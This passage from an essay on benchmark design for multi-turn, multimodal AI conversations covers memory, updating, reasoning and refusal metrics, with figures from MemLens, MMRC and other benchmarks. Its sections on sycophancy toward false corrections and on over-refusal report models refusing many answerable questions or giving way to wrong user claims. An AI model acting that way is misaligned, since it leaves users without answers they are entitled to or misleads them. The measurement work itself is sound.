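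Shi and colleagues then tested the parts of the new user message separately. Adding only the markers between turns left the Thinking model at 37.9%. Inserting an odd but meaningful warning into the model's own reply, saying that the image needed to be inspected again, raised the score to 47.8%. Only a full user turn containing a request brought the score close to normal, so the turn boundary and the request seem to work together.

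This differs from an ordinary update because nobody tells the model that the picture has changed, and a user can't normally swap a picture in the middle of a reply. A smaller test with Gemini 3 Flash Preview was closer to real use, because the new picture arrived in a new user message along with the request to check again. The model scored 86.1%, compared with 88.5% when it saw the picture without any history. This result is fairly reassuring for conversations in which the user announces a new picture.

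If a model has written "there are three red mugs" and the user later sends a new photo of the shelf with a different number, an answer of 3 may come from the old photo or from that sentence. A designer can tell which by running the same conversation with the sentence removed. If the model then answers correctly, the sentence caused the error.

### Corrections that are wrong

The user message that restored the score also hinted that something might be wrong. A useful control would send the same message with the picture unchanged and count how often the model abandons a correct answer. A test with only true corrections rewards sycophancy, the tendency to give way readily to the user.

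If a test contains 100 corrections, all of them true, a model that accepts every correction scores 100%, while a model that checks them first and accepts 90 scores only 90%. If the test also includes 100 false corrections and the checking model rejects 90 of them, it still scores 90% overall, but the model that accepts everything drops to 50%. A model that rejects every correction would also score 50%, so the designer should report scores for true and false corrections separately.

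MemLens doesn't contain this check. Its users' preferences really change, so believing the latest statement is always correct. MMRC likewise defines updating as recognizing changes in facts and user information, so a model gets no credit for resisting a mistaken update. The detection questions in Mem-Gallery come closer, but they ask outright whether there is a conflict, while a user who misremembers a photo gives no such warning.

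A false correction has to contradict something the model can check. If the user says that a mug now costs 5 pounds, the model has no grounds for doubting it, so it would be unfair to mark the answer "5 pounds" as sycophantic. But if the user gives the wrong number of red mugs in a photo, the model can count them. The correction also has to refer explicitly to the photo. If the photo shows three red mugs, "there are five red mugs" could mean that the user has bought two more, whereas "the photo shows five red mugs" can only be a claim about the photo.

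A matched pair of tests can use the mug photo with a fixed conversation history. In one version, the assistant has said that the photo shows five red mugs, and the user replies, "No, it shows three." In the other, the assistant has said three, and the user replies, "No, it shows five." The model is then asked how many red mugs are in the photo, and the correct answer is three in both versions. A model that relies on the photo gets both right, while one that always accepts the user's correction gets only the first right and one that always repeats the earlier answer gets only the second.

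A third version without any correction shows whether the model can count the mugs. If it can't, its answers to the other two versions are weak evidence of whether it gives in to users. The marking instructions should also allow for replies longer than a number, since good replies to a false correction often are. A reply such as "I still count three in the photo, but you may be thinking of another one" should get full marks, and "You're right, there are five" should get none.

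## Testing reasoning across several turns

Reasoning is the hardest of the four abilities to isolate, because a model fails a reasoning question if it is missing any of the facts it needs. To calculate the total price of the mugs, for example, it needs both the count and the new price.

The problem grows with the number of facts. Suppose a question needs three and a model finds each of them 80% of the time. If these chances are independent, it has all three 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time, so a score near 50% is compatible with faultless reasoning. In general, leaving lucky guesses aside:

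score = s × rᵏ

Here r is the chance that the model finds any one fact, k is the number of facts it needs, and s is the chance that it reaches the right answer once it has them all. With eight facts, r = 0.8 and perfect reasoning (s = 1), the score is 17%.

Independence means that missing one fact doesn't change the model's chance of missing another. This assumption often fails in real conversations, for instance when two facts come from the same photo. If the model always finds either all three facts or none, it has them all 80% of the time, and a score of 50% means that its reasoning fails in more than a third of those cases. If it never misses more than one fact at once, it has all three only 40% of the time. A perfect reasoner with an 80% recall rate could therefore score anywhere from 40% to 80%, so a designer can't judge the reasoning from average recall alone.

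### Separating the facts from the inference

As a control, the designer can ask for each needed fact separately, with a fresh copy of the history each time. The designer then checks how often the model got the total right, using only the conversations in which it got every fact right. This removes the need to assume independence. It may still understate the model's reasoning ability, because answering the question about the total also requires working out which facts to look for, whereas a question like "What does a mug cost now?" already specifies the fact.

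Another control supplies all the facts and asks only for the inference: "There are seven mugs and each costs 5 pounds. What do they cost in total?" The score on such questions directly estimates s. The designer can also keep the full history and add one fact at a time to the question. If the score jumps when the question gives the number of mugs but not when it gives the price, the count was the problem. ConvBench similarly replaces a model's earlier answers with correct ones.

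The number of facts can also vary while the inference stays the same. Suppose the user mentions three purchases in different parts of a conversation, and the question always asks for their total. In some versions, the question itself states one, two or all three of the prices. The model always adds the same three numbers, but it has to find fewer of them in the history. Here are the expected scores for two imaginary models:

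| Prices the model has to find | Adds perfectly, finds each price 80% of the time | Finds every price, adds correctly 51% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 80% | 51% |
| 2 | 64% | 51% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% |

An ordinary test contains only the last row, where the two models look identical.

### Choosing numbers that reveal the mistake

A designer can also choose the numbers so that each likely mistake produces a different wrong answer. The wrong totals of 28 and 15 pounds for the mugs already work this way, but 12 is ambiguous. The model may have made both of those mistakes, or it may have added seven and five instead of multiplying them. Changing the prices removes this overlap:

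| What the model did | Price rises from 4 to 5 pounds | Price rises from 11 to 13 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 35 | 91 |
| Used the old price | 28 | 77 |
| Counted only the red mugs | 15 | 39 |
| Both of these | 12 | 33 |
| Added instead of multiplying | 12 | 20 |
| Counted only the blue mugs | 20 | 52 |
| Saw five mugs and used the old price | 20 | 55 |

With prices of 11 and 13 pounds, two different counts can't produce the same total unless the model counts at least eleven mugs. But different mistakes can still lead to the same total. A model could answer 39 because it left out the blue mugs on purpose or because it could make out only three mugs, so the designer still needs to ask for the count separately. Yes-or-no questions are even less informative because they have only one wrong answer.

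The method also works without numbers. In one task from *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a user complains about cat hair on the couch and, 43 turns later, asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which are deadly to cats. A list with lilies suggests that the model lost track of the cat. A list without lilies but with tulips, which are also toxic to cats, suggests that the model remembered the cat but didn't check every flower or hadn't learned that tulips are toxic. Grok 4.5 remembered the cat and recognized the danger of lilies, but still recommended other toxic flowers.

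Hy-MultiTurn is a Chinese, text-only benchmark of 209 tasks, released in July 2026. In another of its tasks, the user keeps changing a subscription's monthly fee and annual discount, and the model must calculate the final annual price as fee × 12 × discount. The user mentions three fees (99, 79 and 129) and three discounts (0.8, 0.75 and 0.85). These give nine possible annual prices, all different, so a wrong price can show which outdated value the model used. One weakness is that the fee starts and ends at 99, so a model that ignored every fee change would still use the right fee.

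On tasks of this type, Ye and colleagues also found that part of the apparent reasoning problem came from the models' own earlier replies. Seventeen models averaged 61.3% when the history included those replies and 75.1% when it contained only the user's messages. The user's facts and the final question were the same in both cases, so the inference was no easier in the second.

### When the error label and the experiment disagree

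MemLens has 143 questions that require combining facts from three to eight sessions. Of these, 50 require a sum (such as the total spent on weights), 46 require a count (such as the number of cats the user has), and 47 depend on whether two mentions refer to the same thing. With histories of 32,000 tokens, the best model, Kimi-K2.5, answered 44.06% correctly, and no other model scored above 33%.

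These low scores may come from failing to find the facts rather than from poor reasoning. GPT-5.4 got 69.5% on questions about a single fact. If it found each fact in the harder questions at that rate, independently, perfect reasoning would give it 34% on questions with three facts and 23% on those with four. It scored about 28%. Kimi-K2.5 scored higher than the same calculation predicts. It got 54.8% on single facts, which would limit it to 16% on the harder questions. Its misses may fall on the same questions, the facts in these questions may be easier to find, or it may have guessed some answers.

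Ren and colleagues classified the errors models made with 128,000-token histories and labelled 73% of those on multi-session questions as "reasoning" errors. But when given only the evidence, GPT-5.4 answered 100% of the multi-session questions correctly and Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 90.21%. If poor reasoning had caused most of these two models' errors, removing the rest of the history shouldn't have helped nearly this much.

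The appendix on error types explains the contradiction. It defines a "computation slip", which counts as a reasoning error, as wrong arithmetic on the right numbers. But the program applies this label whenever the model's answer and the correct answer are different numbers, without checking which numbers the model used. In one published case, the user had spent $260 on coffee makers and the model answered $150. The model may have added wrong, but it would also have answered $150 if it had missed a $110 purchase.

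A wrong "yes" or "no" is also labeled a reasoning error. Since most of these questions ask for a number or a yes or no, the 73% largely reflects the format of the answers. But when a model answered "You have spent a total of $40 on blenders" instead of $433.99, the error got a different label, apparently because the program couldn't parse a full sentence as a number.

The labels also leave out questions that a model declined to answer. In the shortest histories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 59 of the 143 questions and got 19 of them right. The labels cover its 40 wrong answers but not the 84 questions it declined, which make up two-thirds of its failures.

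Ren and colleagues warn in the appendix that the reasoning share will be large for such questions no matter how well a model finds the evidence, and that readers should check it against the evidence-only test. They conclude that models mostly fail to collect the evidence. For example, a model that finds only four of six sessions will get the count wrong even if it counts perfectly.

I think this conclusion is broadly right for the two models tested, but the experiment removes more than the need to search the history. When the input contains only purchases of weights, a model can get the total by adding every price. In the full history, it must also identify which purchases count, which is arguably part of the reasoning. A better control would include a few purchases of other sports equipment in the shortened input. The result also provides little evidence about the smaller models in the benchmark,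 some of which may really be bad at adding and counting.

### Flat curves at the bottom of the scale

Phi4-Multimodal, a small model, scored 20.3% on the multi-session questions in histories of 32,000 tokens and 22.4% at 128,000, while Kimi-K2.5 fell from 44.1% to 28.7%. Phi4-Multimodal's lack of decline is a floor effect, because its score at 32,000 tokens was already too low to fall much further. A model can get some of these questions right by guessing "no" or a small number, and longer histories don't make guessing any harder.

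Ren and colleagues recognize the problem and put the floor "near 30%", which seems too high because the 27 models averaged only about 21% even in the shortest histories. The floor also varies by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 2.8% in the longest histories, which is possible because a model that declines to answer gets no lucky guesses.

The average curve is also less flat than it looks. Among the 25 models with scores at both lengths, the multi-session average fell from about 21% to 16%, and the single-fact average from about 51% to 34%. The multi-session drop is much smaller in points, but it is about a quarter of the original score, compared with a third for single facts. A designer can avoid much of this confusion by measuring how well models guess without the history and by including easier questions, so that scores have room to fall.

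### Controlling the number of steps

Hy-MultiTurn varies the length of the conversation, the amount of irrelevant talk and how colloquially the user writes, but not the number of reasoning steps. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Twists and Turns*, a benchmark from November that is also text-only. They first draw a research or software project as a graph, in which each node is a step, such as a hypothesis or a test result, and each link shows how two steps are related. A language model then turns the graph into a conversation and writes questions about selected parts of it. The benchmark has 224 conversations and 2,018 questions, each with a list of the turns needed to answer it.

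Accuracy falls steadily as the number of nodes containing evidence rises. But Dai and colleagues grouped the questions by this number after writing them, so questions with more evidence may also demand a different kind of inference. They could have used the graph to run a cleaner test, in which the same question depends on a chain of two, four or six links, but they didn't.

They did run an evidence-only control, with Qwen-3.8 27B as the model:

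| What the question covers | Whole conversation | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Closely connected steps | 65.7% | 78.3% |
| Steps far apart in the project | 61.6% | 78.6% |
| Several steps of the same type | 48.9% | 60.1% |

Here, unlike in MemLens, removing the filler leaves many errors. Questions about steps of the same type often require the model to tell similar experiments or versions apart, which Dai and colleagues argue is difficult even when the model is given the right turns. Some of the remaining errors may instead have occurred because the language model that chose the evidence turns left out something important, or because the judge model gave no credit to answers with any irrelevant detail. Guessing isn't a major factor, since the model scored only 1.73% when it saw the question alone.

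A label can also make a reasoning problem look like a memory problem. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, Kawada (2026) gave models scheduling, seating and logic puzzles in which each turn adds one to three conditions. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth. A program kept a list of the conditions and checked each answer against it. After a repair step that told models what they had got wrong, 98% to 100% of the remaining wrong answers broke a condition on the list even though all the conditions could be met together, and Kawada concludes that the models "forget".

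But a puzzle with twelve conditions is harder than one with two, even for someone who has them all written down. One method in the same paper gave the model a running list of the conditions, and gpt-oss-120b scored 2.3 points lower with it than with ordinary prompting. The list may have contained mistakes, but the result is still hard to explain if forgetting is the main problem. A better test would give the model all the conditions of the final puzzle in a single message. If the model still failed, the difficulty would lie in solving the puzzle.

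## Testing refusal when the information is missing

A question like the one about the teapot's price is easy to write. It is harder to show that a model refused to answer because the information was missing, and not because it refuses often.

### Making a question unanswerable

Designers mostly use three methods:

- They ask about something that never came up, like the teapot.
- They take a question that has an answer and remove its evidence. In the mug conversation, they would take out the photo and ask how many red mugs there were.
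- They build the question on a false premise, such as "What did I pay to replace the broken mug?" when no mug broke.

Removing the evidence gives the cleanest comparison because the same question can be asked after two histories that differ only in whether they include the photo. If a model answers "3" with the photo and refuses without it, the photo made the difference. The teapot question has no answerable version for comparison. A model could refuse it just because the word "teapot" appears nowhere else, and still invent a number of mugs when the photo is missing. A question with a false premise also tests whether the model will contradict the user, since a model that notices the mistake may still go along with it.

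To make the question "What does a mug cost now?" unanswerable, the designer has to delete both price messages. If only the message with the new price is deleted, the question still has an answer, which is 4 pounds. If the question asks for the total price and only the photo is missing, the best reply is a partial answer that a mug costs 5 pounds but the user never said how many there are. Deleting a photo also shortens the history and can leave a trace, such as "here's my shelf" with nothing attached. It is safer to replace the message with one of the same length that has a photo of something else at the same size.

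In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) tested whether such traces are enough to predict if a question is answerable. They trained small classifiers on the question alone or the image alone. On MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark, classifiers that used only the text of the question and its options reached 90% accuracy. Another benchmark, TUBench, includes questions made unanswerable by blanking out cells in a table, and for one type of question, classifiers that used only the image were more than 99% accurate. A vision-language model may not use these cues, but a benchmark designer can't assume that it doesn't.

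About half of the 2,079 items in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) are unanswerable. To avoid crude edits, a program first checks how much each question depends on its image, then alters the image if the question needs it and the text otherwise. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) applies both kinds of change to the same items, which shows whether a model's response follows the image or the text.

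Ren and colleagues say in MemLens that they made the refusal questions by removing evidence. One example asks how many cables are visible on a bridge after the bridge photo has been removed, which fits this description. But their prompt for writing refusal questions calls for questions about details that never came up. Its example is "How many fish are there in my 30-gallon tank?", when the user has mentioned only a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon tank. The 90 refusal questions may therefore mix the two methods. The evidence-only test left out all 90, so it doesn't provide scores for answerable versions of them.

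### Why the refusal rate isn't enough

Xue and colleagues score refusal in MMRC partly with a measure they call "refuse precision":

refuse precision = Σ 1(Dᵢ) / Σ 1(Eᵢ)

MMRC scores refusal as the percentage of its 4,600 refusal questions on which the model refuses, matching the reference answer. Because all of these questions call for a refusal, a model that refuses everything would score 100%, higher than both people (93.26%) and GPT-4o (68.28%).

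The name is also misleading, because precision normally means the share of a model's refusals that were right. For the program that always refuses, that share would be 4,600 of the 28,720 questions, or 16%. MMRC's other scores would expose such an extreme case, but a milder habit of refusing too much would be harder to spot because those scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers.

Suppose a test has 100 answerable questions and their 100 unanswerable twins. Model A refuses 90 of the unanswerable questions and 40 of the answerable ones. Model B refuses 70 and 5. If every answer that either model attempts on an answerable question is right, the results are:

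| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate (unanswerable questions refused) | 90% | 70% |
| False refusal rate (answerable questions refused) | 40% | 5% |
| Precision (refusals that were right) | 69% | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 82.5% |
| Pairs with both twins right | 50–60% | 65–70% |

Model A refuses 90% of unanswerable questions and correctly answers 60% of answerable ones, while model B refuses 70% and correctly answers 95%. A has the higher refusal rate, but B has the higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of these two percentages. B scores 82.5% and A scores 75%. A model that always refuses scores 50%.

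The last row shows dual accuracy, a stricter measure from MM-UPD. As *Dr. No* (2026) explains, a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the solvable version and refuses the unsolvable one, so a model that always refuses scores zero. The table gives ranges because the totals don't show how A's and B's mistakes are spread over the pairs.

B's lead in balanced accuracy depends on enough of its answers being right. If each model gets half of its attempted answers right, A scores 60% and B scores 58.75%. They tie when each gets about 57% right. A designer should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for the answerable questions.

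### Willingness and ability

A and B differ in how readily they refuse and in how well they tell the two kinds of question apart. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two:

ability = z(H) − z(F)

willingness = [z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the refusal rate and F is the false refusal rate. The function z converts a rate to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(90%) = 1.28. Model A scores 1.53 for ability and 0.51 for willingness, while B scores 2.17 and −0.56. B is therefore better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but A is more willing to refuse. A model that refuses 90% of both kinds of question scores zero for ability.

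These formulas assume that the model's internal signal for whether a question is answerable is normally distributed, with the same spread for answerable and unanswerable questions. They give no finite value when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%. To avoid the assumption about distributions, a designer can run the test with several prompts that encourage refusal to different degrees and plot H against F for each.

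*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompt encouraging refusal made Qwen3-VL-8B better at refusing but worse at answering, which would be expected if the prompt only made the model more willing to refuse. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning gave a better balance between refusing and answering.

He and Chen also compared two ways of asking. They gave eleven models 300 questions about single photos. In one condition the models simply received the question. In the other they had to say whether it was answerable. The averages were:

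| | Unanswerable, recognized | Answerable, wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, plain question | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Open models, asked whether it is answerable | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Closed models, plain question | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Closed models, asked whether it is answerable | 94.9% | 31.6% |

Asking outright made the models much more likely to reject a question, but this doesn't fully explain the results. The ability formula, applied to the closed models' averages, gives about 1.1 for the plain questions and 2.1 for the explicit ones.

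A model may detect that a question is unanswerable even when its response to the plain question doesn't show it. In the internal activity of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answerable and unanswerable questions were almost as easy to separate when the model was answering directly as when it was judging answerability. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in text-only reasoning models, which detected that a problem was unsolvable but didn't say so. Benchmarks should use the plain question to measure what users will experience, and ask outright whether the question is answerable to measure what a model can recognize.

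### Refusal in long conversations

The standard MemLens prompt invites models to reply "Insufficient information", so its scores are for prompted refusal. On this basis refusal is the easiest ability in the shortest histories, of 32,000 tokens. Several models refused 88 of the 90 unanswerable questions, or 97.78%. Ren and colleagues also counted how many of the 699 answerable questions ten of the models refused, which makes it possible to calculate the other measures:

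| | Unanswerable, refused | Answerable, refused | Answerable, right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 51% | 29% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 36% | 47% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89% | 12% | 55% | 72% |
| GLM-4.6V | 93% | 4% | 47% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 93% | 3% | 50% | 72% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 69% | 1% | 43% | 56% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6V look similar in the first column, but Claude refused 353 of the answerable questions and GLM-4.6V refused 29.

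Some of these 353 refusals may reflect failures of memory rather than judgment. A model that can't find the photo of the mugs should say that it doesn't know how many were red. GLM-4.6V rarely refused answerable questions and got about 340 of them wrong, compared with about 150 for Claude. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

The evidence-only control helps show whether a model refuses because it can't find the answer or out of habit. If a model still refuses when given just the relevant photo, poor memory isn't the reason. GPT-5.4 answered about 93% of the evidence-only questions correctly, so it can't have refused more than about 7% of them. In the shortest full histories, it refused 36% of the answerable questions. Most of those refusals must therefore be related to the longer input, most likely because the model didn't find the right picture. Ren and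 colleagues didn't run this control on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can also ask again and require a best guess. If the guesses are right far more often than chance, the model was being too cautious.

Refusal gets much worse in longer histories. GLM-4.6V's score on the 90 questions fell from 93.33% at 32,000 tokens to 64.44% at 64,000 and 30.00% at 128,000. The average for the 25 models with scores at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens fell from about 81% to 55%. Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.5 all stayed above 93%.

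Ren and colleagues attribute the decline to filler that causes models to make things up. A longer history contains more photos that a model could mistake for the missing one, but the wording of the prompt may also contribute. The invitation to refuse comes before the conversation, while the instruction "Directly output the answer with no extra output" comes after it, just before the question. At 128,000 tokens, the invitation may have too little effect on the model's answer. Repeating it next to the question would test this.

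Most models also attempted more of the answerable questions at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, although their accuracy was lower. This suggests they became less willing to refuse in general. The published refusal counts cover only the shortest histories, so they can't show how much of GLM-4.6V's fall came from less willingness to refuse and how much from a weaker ability to tell answerable from unanswerable questions.

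### Scores that rest on 22 questions

Five of the seven memory systems in MemLens scored between 9% and 23% on refusal in the shortest histories. Ren and colleagues tested these systems on a quarter of the benchmark, which contains only 22 refusal questions, so a single question is worth 4.5 points. These are the scores with 95% confidence intervals, calculated by the Wilson method:

| | Refused | Score | 95% interval |
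|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-T1 | 2 of 22 | 9% | 3–28% |
| MemAgent-7B | 3 of 22 | 14% | 5–33% |
| M3-Agent | 3 of 22 | 14% | 5–33% |
| M3C | 4 of 22 | 18% | 7–39% |
| M2A | 5 of 22 | 23% | 10–43% |
| MemOS | 15 of 22 | 68% | 47–84% |
| Mem0 | 17 of 22 | 77% | 57–90% |

The order of the first five means very little, but the gap between them and the last two is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

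Ren and colleagues think the reason is training. They say that the first five all use models further trained for memory tasks, and that this training rewards right answers but not refusals. MemOS and Mem0 use ordinary models. The explanation is plausible, but M2A doesn't fit it well. According to an appendix, M2A runs on the same weights as the standard Qwen3-VL-8B, which refused 18 of the same 22 questions when it read the conversation directly. If the weights are identical, M2A's low score must come from the rest of the system. One possible cause is that its search step always returns something that looks relevant.

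MemAgent-7B is better evidence for the training explanation. It uses a retrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, while Mem0 and MemOS with the ordinary version refused 22 and 20 of the 22 questions, respectively. However, Mem0 with that model also got only 2 of 61 information-extraction questions right. A system that finds almost nothing will score very well on refusal, so Mem0's perfect score is weak evidence of skill.

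### Larger models and reasoning models

Xue and colleagues reported that larger models refuse less, but this held for only some of the model families in MMRC, and newer work doesn't support it as a general rule. In MemLens, Gemma3's refusal score rises with size from 14% to 53% to 69% in the shortest histories. Qwen3-VL also mostly improves with size, though part of that may be a greater willingness to refuse in general. The 235B version refused 98% of the unanswerable questions and 21% of the answerable ones, compared with 90% and 8% for the 8B version. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 text datasets, including questions with false premises and missing details, and found that scale made little difference.

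Zhu and colleagues found no steady trend with size either. Their benchmark has more than 41,000 image-question pairs and scores both answerable and unanswerable questions. Many of the answerable ones deliberately include a false or irrelevant premise, or ask two things when the image can settle only one. For example, a user might ask "Since my sister made these mugs, how many are red?" The photo can't confirm who made the mugs, but the model can still count the red ones. A model that refuses to answer such questions loses marks.

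Each MMOOC score is the average of a correctness score and a rating of the reasons given. On open-ended questions, with every category weighted equally, Gemma-4-26B scores 69% on the unanswerable questions and 73% on the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-122B scores 48% and 83%, so Gemma leads on the unanswerable questions and Qwen on the answerable ones. The two sets contain different questions, though, and one may be harder.

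Claude Opus 4.6 has a stranger result because both its scores are low, at 27% and 30%. Refusing too much or too little would normally lower only one of them. The model averages 81% on the answerable yes-or-no questions, so the low scores seem more likely to come from a problem with the format or marking of its longer replies than from an inability to read the pictures.

The effect of reasoning is less clear than that of size. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made refusal worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. In the shortest MemLens histories, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL refused less often than the Instruct version at four of five sizes. The smallest Thinking model's refusal rate fell from 88% in those histories to 14% at 128,000 tokens. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to reasoning that was cut off before it finished. If so, the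 test setup may be as responsible as the model.

Pan, Xie and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite with *MT-Video-Bench*, a benchmark of 1,000 dialogues about videos with fixed histories. Refusal is one of its six tasks. Turning on reasoning raised the refusal score by 0.5 to 6 points in five of six comparisons, but the score of the 4B version of Qwen3-VL fell by 11 points. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored only 57.74%, and Pan and colleagues call refusal a universal bottleneck.

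Gemini-2.5-Pro's 57.74% is the share of checks its replies passed, not the share of questions it refused. A judge model marks each reply against five yes-or-no checks on its accuracy and on how well it does the task. A reply can lose points for explaining a refusal badly, and may still pass some checks if it invents an answer. The score therefore can't be compared with the 97.78% in MemLens, where the prompt supplies the words of the refusal and the model only has to repeat them.

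## Controlling for conversation length

In MemLens, memory, updating and refusal scores all fell as the histories got longer. A longer history also has more turns, more pictures, more topics and more facts that resemble the right one, and any of these could lower a score.

Some designers use one of these quantities as a proxy for the others. *COHERENCE* (2026), a test of how well models connect text and images in mixed documents, measures length by the number of images, because the token count rises with it. Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy falls very steadily, by about 4.5 points per extra image, but the drop could come from the images, the tokens or harder documents.

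### Taking length apart

Suppose the test question is how many red mugs were in the user's photo. A designer can vary six quantities while holding the others nearly constant:

| Quantity | Settings | How to change it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 12 or 48 | Split the same filler into more messages |
| Tokens, text and images together | 16,000 or 48,000 | Write longer filler messages |
| Images | 1 or 5 | Swap filler text for irrelevant photos that use as many tokens |
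| Distance from photo to question | 4,000 or 12,000 tokens | Move filler from before the photo to after it |
| Competing facts | 0 or 4 | Change four sentences about other people's bicycles into sentences about their mugs |
| Topic changes | 2 or 8 | Group the filler by topic, or alternate between topics |

Every combination of these settings would take 64 versions of each question. Eight well-chosen versions are enough for a first estimate:

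| Version | Turns | Tokens | Images | Distance | Competing facts | Topic changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 16,000 | 1 | 12,000 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 48 | 16,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 48,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 48 | 48,000 | 1 | 12,000 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 12 | 16,000 | 5 | 12,000 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 48 | 16,000 | 5 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |
| G | 12 | 48,000 | 5 | 4,000 | 0 | 8 |
| H | 48 | 48,000 | 5 | 12,000 | 4 | 8 |

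The estimated effect of turns is the average score on B, D, F and H minus the average on A, C, E and G. Both groups contain each setting of the other factors equally often, so the other effects cancel out. The same method works for the other columns.

This design is weak because it assumes the effects simply add up. Suppose extra photos do no harm alone but lower the score by 20 points when there are also competing facts about mugs. Only versions F and H combine the two, and both have 48 turns, so the results would wrongly show a 10-point loss from the number of turns. Adding the mirror image of each version, with every setting reversed, removes this error and brings the total to sixteen versions.

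*MT-PingEval* (2026) varies the number of turns in a similar way. Two models each hold part of the information needed for a task and must solve it by exchanging messages. The benchmark fixes the total number of tokens the models may write and varies how many turns those tokens are split across. On an image-analysis task, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the number of turns rose. The models didn't have to use all their tokens, so the conversations may still have differed in length.

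### Curves from natural conversations

MMRC's conversations run from 4 to 22 turns, and Xue and colleagues found that all three memory scores fall as conversations get longer. Models did worst on facts from the middle, and they also gave the middle less attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) than the beginning and end. Xue and colleagues suggest that this uneven attention causes the problem.

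This may be right, but the long and short conversations come from different users, cover different topics and include replies from different models. Topic could matter a lot, since models averaged 3.23 out of 5 on professional conversations and 2.61 on everyday ones. If everyday conversations tend to run longer, scores would fall with length even if length did no harm. Confused answers could also make conversations longer, because users may need more turns to sort them out.

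The result for the middle of the conversation has a similar problem. Users may state their main facts at the start and return to them at the end, which would leave the more obscure details in the middle. Both of MMRC's curves therefore show only correlations. Moving the same fact to different positions in the same conversation would show whether position matters.

*MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve. It has 400 medical conversations averaging 22 turns, and scores on four types of question decline between turns 10 and 35. Here too, each point on the curve comes from a different set of conversations.

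Attrition is another problem for turn-by-turn curves. In *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) tested models on real exchanges between patients and doctors on Reddit. All 238 test conversations include turns 0 to 2, but only 109 reach turn 3, 61 reach turn 4 and 40 reach turn 5.

GPT-5's average fell from 75.2 points at turn 0 to 59.0 at turn 2. Both averages cover the same conversations, so attrition can't explain the drop, though harder follow-up questions might. The average for turns 3 to 5 is slightly higher, at 61.4, possibly because 129 conversations had ended by then and the remaining ones were easier for the model.

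Attrition can also make the average score drop sharply when no conversation gets worse. If the 40 longest conversations, the only ones to reach turn 5, scored 40 points at every turn and the other 198 scored 80, the average would fall from 73 at turn 0 to 40 at turn 5.

One remedy is to compare only conversations that reach the last turn plotted. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how users' requests develop, does this by tracking the first five user turns of conversations that have at least five. For turns 0 to 5 of THREADMED-QA, this would leave 40 conversations, and the result would apply only to patients who ask many questions.

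### The same question in longer histories

Ren and colleagues avoid attrition in MemLens by placing each question and its evidence in histories of 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. They count text and image tokens on one scale. They also use the fixed ratio of text to images and the random positions described earlier, and they keep the four messages of each update question in order.

The stated lengths are only approximate. The shortest histories contain about 20 images, which alone would take up 40,000 tokens at the stated 2,000 tokens per image. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same image, so two models may receive inputs of quite different sizes at the same nominal length. This matters little when comparing one model's scores at different lengths.

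Ren and colleagues report that as conversations grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, average scores fell by about 20 points on questions about a single fact (17 when counting only the models tested at both lengths) and 12 points on update questions. The drop varied widely between models. On single-fact questions, GPT-5.4 lost 9 points, while Qwen3.5-122B, which started 5 points ahead, lost 31.

Compared with MMRC's curve, these losses are much better evidence that longer histories lower scores, because the question and the evidence needed to answer it stay the same. But they don't show which part of the added length is responsible. Between the shortest and longest histories, the number of chats rises from 14 to 93 and the number of images from 20 to 138, and the number of turns, the number of topics and the typical distance to the evidence also increase.

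Ren and colleagues tested the vision-language models only up to 128,000 tokens but ran the memory systems at all four lengths. Six of the seven memory systems stayed within 7 points of their 32,000-token score up to 256,000 tokens. These systems pass only selected material to the answering model, so its input may hardly grow as the conversation gets longer. Several also scored so low at 32,000 tokens that they had little room to fall.

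Constructed histories are less realistic than real conversations. Real users repeat the facts that matter to them, refer back to old photos and return to unfinished topics, which gives a model more chances to find a fact. The filler in MemLens doesn't do this, so the benchmark's scores may exaggerate how often a model would lose track of something important to a user, while being fair for a detail the user mentioned once. MemLens's shortest histories also have about 140 turns, roughly nine times MMRC's average.

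*TurnWise* (2026), by contrast, limits conversations to eight user turns so that a model's ability to handle long inputs does not affect the comparison of single-turn and multi-turn conversations. Designers who need long histories can use real chats as filler and add the same evidence and question to each. The filler is then natural, but the transitions between chats are still artificial.

### Length when there is nothing to search for

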